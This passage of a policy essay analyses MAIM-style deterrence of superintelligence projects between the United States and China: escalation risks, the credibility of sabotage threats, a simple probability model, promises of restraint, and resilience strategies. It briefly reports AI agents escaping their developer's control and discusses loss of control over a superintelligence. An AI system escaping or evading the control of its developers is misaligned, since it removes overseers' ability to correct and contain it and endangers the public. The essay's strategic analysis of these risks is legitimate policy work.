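Arnold also fears a spiral in which each side considers attacking because it thinks the other is about to attack. Spying could make this worse, because an agent who can see how close a laboratory is to superintelligence can probably also steal its methods. The laboratory therefore has no reason to treat the agent as a harmless inspector.

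Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility raises the risk of war, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. Without MAIM, frightened states would still spy on and misjudge each other, and they would have no agreed escalation ladder or inspections to limit the damage. This argument is persuasive if states are already inclined to attack. If they are not, MAIM could make matters worse by encouraging them to prepare sabotage and treat it as legitimate. A mistake they would otherwise have ignored could then lead to an attack.

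### Threats between nuclear powers

A more basic doubt is whether anyone would believe the threat. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, responded to MAIM within days of its publication. As Mazarr later summarized their case, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also thought that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could then prevent the attack, which would give states a reason to move fast. They warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

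Wildeford and Delaney point out that the target can make threats too. In 2018 the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and if Americans expect this, China's threat will not deter them. If Fearon is right that superintelligence would not protect a state from nuclear retaliation, China has less to fear from losing the race, which makes its threat even weaker.

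In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little encouragement to prepare attacks on a rival's computers, because that is already their job. The two writers also expect opinion to change. Launching missiles at a data center seems outrageous now, just as mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. If leaders come to see a bid for superintelligence as an attempt at total domination, they may regard sabotage as self-defense.

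The reply is convincing about covert sabotage but much less so about open attacks. This leaves MAIM with an awkward choice. The sabotage that states would plausibly carry out would mostly cause delays. A large missile strike might set a country back for years, but a nuclear power would have to be desperate to order one.

Covert sabotage is also a poor way to warn a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM works even if the victim cannot tell who was responsible, because the risk of sabotage is enough to discourage a project. But they also want early, mild sabotage to show a rival that it has crossed a line. A company whose training run fails for no obvious reason may blame a software bug. Even if it suspects sabotage, it will not know which country objected or to what.

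### How the regime depends on belief

MAIM asks leaders to believe in superintelligence enough to threaten a nuclear power over it, but not so much that they would pursue it despite such threats. Let q be the probability that leaders give to superintelligence being decisive, and π the probability that sabotage stops a project. If losing the race would cost a state L, and sabotage would cost it A in retaliation and other risks, its threat is believable when

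q × π × L > A

The racing state would gain G from success, and the attempt costs it K. It goes ahead in spite of the threat when

q × (1 − π) × G > K

Deterrence therefore works only if q lies between two limits:

A/(πL) < q < K/((1 − π)G)

Suppose L and G are both 100, A and K are both 10, and sabotage works 80 percent of the time. Deterrence is then stable only if leaders put the chance that superintelligence will be decisive between 12.5 and 50 percent. If they put it at 5 percent, the rival makes no threat. If they put it at 90 percent, the racing state goes ahead even though it expects sabotage, and the rival carries out its threat. If sabotage works only half the time, the two limits meet at 20 percent and no level of belief produces stable deterrence.

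Threatening to attack targets beyond AI would increase what a leader stands to lose by racing. If the threat doubles K to 20, the upper limit rises from 50 to 100 percent, so even leaders certain of superintelligence gain nothing by racing. But attacking those targets also invites heavier retaliation. If A rises to 30, the lower limit rises to 37.5 percent, and the rival must be much more confident of superintelligence before anyone believes its threat. Abecassis expects MAIM to need this kind of punishment, which he considers far more dangerous than sabotaging the project itself.

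Not all leaders reason this way. Abecassis notes that many governments dislike risk and might abandon a project that would probably fail, however large the reward. Others might take extreme risks out of fear or ambition.

The two governments may also estimate q differently. If American leaders put q at 60 percent and Chinese leaders at 10 percent, the United States races and China makes no threat. If the estimates were reversed, China might sabotage an American project that American leaders regarded as ordinary business.

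### What governments were doing in late 2026

Governments' recent behavior does not support the claim that MAIM already describes the situation. Abecassis asked in 2025 why, apart from export controls, states were not already threatening or sabotaging each other's AI projects. As of December 2026, neither the United States nor China appears to have announced a policy of doing so. Covert sabotage might never become public, but deterrence requires the other side to know about the threat.

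Mazarr (2026) found that American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there. Most reports on Chinese thinking described a gradual competition in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model. On both sides, q seemed to be below the formula's lower limit.

Some American experts were more worried. In September 2026, Wilkins reported in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026) on a proposal that the United States begin preparing for possible attacks on Chinese data centers to keep China from reaching AGI. WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026) attributes the proposal to Jacob Stokes and connects it with CNAS, the Washington think tank. Its headline says the United States should bomb the data centers, which goes further than preparing for possible attacks. Stokes no longer works for the government, so his proposal was not American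 policy, but Chinese officials could take it as a sign of what Washington was considering.

That same month, fears of a catastrophe for humanity put AI at the top of the agenda for an upcoming meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Such a catastrophe would hurt both countries, giving their leaders a reason to cooperate. The fear behind MAIM is partly that one country will dominate the others, which would benefit that country.

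Attacks on data centers may also become common for reasons other than stopping superintelligence. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may increasingly target them to harm a rival. Mueller suggests that in a war over Taiwan, either side might attack the other's AI industry simply to weaken it. The victim could mistake an ordinary act of war for an attempt to stop superintelligence, or the other way around.

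### Promises not to exploit a lead

A state could instead make its rivals less afraid of its success. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could easily do so. They claim only that governments should compare this policy with the others, not that it is the best one.

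A promise of restraint is hard to believe partly because of what Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. A penalty that would restrain the United States today might not restrain it once it is much stronger. If AI made the country ten times richer, for example, a $1 trillion fine would hurt it about as much as a $100 billion fine would now. Foreign governments that can now punish a broken promise by refusing to trade might have no influence left.

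The other is the type-shift problem, in which a country's intentions change. A president may sincerely promise restraint, but a later one may not feel bound by the promise, and power could change the first president's views. If each change of government carries a 10 percent chance of an aggressive leader, the chance of at least one in three changes is 27 percent.

A country cannot prove its good intentions here by spending money, although costly signals often help in other disputes. Suppose avoiding a preventive attack is worth 10 to a restrained country and 60 to an aggressive one, because the aggressive country would also gain 50 from dominating its rivals later. The restrained country would pay up to 10 for a signal, but the aggressive country would pay the same amount and then break its promise, so rivals learn nothing from the payment.

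A signal must attach a penalty to breaking the promise, and in this example the penalty must exceed 50, the gain from domination. A public promise puts the country's reputation at stake, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if they benefited from it. Patell and Guest consider a deposit that the United States would forfeit if it broke its word. That penalty would not depend on voters, but the deposit would have to be enormous, and its holder would have to protect it from the most powerful country in the world.

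The strongest option is to make domination impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. Developers might build AI systems that cannot design decisive weapons, or that refuse to help anyone overthrow a foreign government. But developers cannot yet make AI refuse reliably, and rivals would want proof that there were no secret systems without the safeguard. An AI that refused to help with conquest might still make scientific discoveries that people could use for conquest. It would also have to pass this refusal on to every AI it helped build.

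These problems are most severe if a rival is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power. A real rival would be unsure whether such power is possible, whether the United States will get it, and whether it would abuse it. If the rival puts these probabilities at 30, 50 and 40 percent, it sees a 6 percent chance of losing its independence. If it would attack once that chance reached 5 percent, the United States only has to reduce the probability of abuse from 40 to 30 percent, which lowers the total to 4.5 percent. If the rival were certain that the United States would gain such power, the United States would have to reduce the probability of abuse to below 5 percent.

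Imperfect measures could therefore be enough. Patell and Guest suggest combining regular diplomacy with internal government rules on who may use powerful AI and for what. Companies could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. The promises might not have to last forever, because a rival may expect to catch up.

A Chinese government that doubts the importance of superintelligence has little reason to carry out MAIM's threat to sabotage American laboratories, and a modest American promise may be enough to reassure it. If its doubts disappear, the threat becomes more believable and American promises become less believable. The best time to make promises may therefore be before most officials think they are needed.

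### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr proposes a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He does not expect the two countries to trust these promises much, so he also proposes better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and above all resilience. To become more resilient, countries would disperse and protect their data centers, strengthen computer security, and prepare essential services to keep working during an attack.

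It relies on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields. In that case, no single moment would give one country complete dominance, and leaders would have less reason to panic. He expects the greater danger to come from separate incidents, such as terrorists using AI or systems escaping control, and wrote that the first could come within months. The escape of OpenAI's agents, which the company revealed that July, supports this part of his forecast.

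The evidence on gradual progress is more mixed. AI is still better at some kinds of work than others, as Mazarr expected. But the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic makes it less safe to assume that progress will stay gradual. If it comes in large steps, two governments that distrust each other may not keep their promises, though protected data centers and working hospitals would still be useful.

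RAND's "AGI Rideout" strategy, which Frelinger and Mueller published in April 2026, depends less on the speed of progress. In nuclear strategy, a country that can ride out an attack and then respond does not have to shoot first. Frelinger and Mueller want to give the United States similar security by making its AI industry harder to cripple and by developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Their priority is to avoid disaster and keep options open whatever happens, rather than to win the race or slow it.

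Under MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues want data centers exposed enough that a rival can disable them, whereas Mazarr and the Rideout strategy would protect them. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a state that hardens its projects and refuses to negotiate reveals hostile intentions. A government could make its electricity supply and hospitals more resilient under either policy.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggest controlling how armed forces use AI instead of limiting AI itself. An ordinary arms control treaty would be difficult because civilian and military AI look so similar that inspectors could catch cheating only by examining secrets neither side wants to reveal. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military systems to use recognizable hardware or markings. Such a rule could reduce some false alarms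 about weapons, but it would be less useful against a company's superintelligence project, which might look entirely civilian until someone used the result for war.

Defenses against a rival's attack also do little to protect against a rival's accident. If another country loses control of a superintelligence, a well-defended American data center will not stop the system, and a promise not to interfere with that country's project could make matters worse. MAIM at least gives states a reason to intervene before such an accident. Supporters of resilience would need another way to act early, such as joint safety tests or an agreement to pause if either country sees signs that it is losing control.
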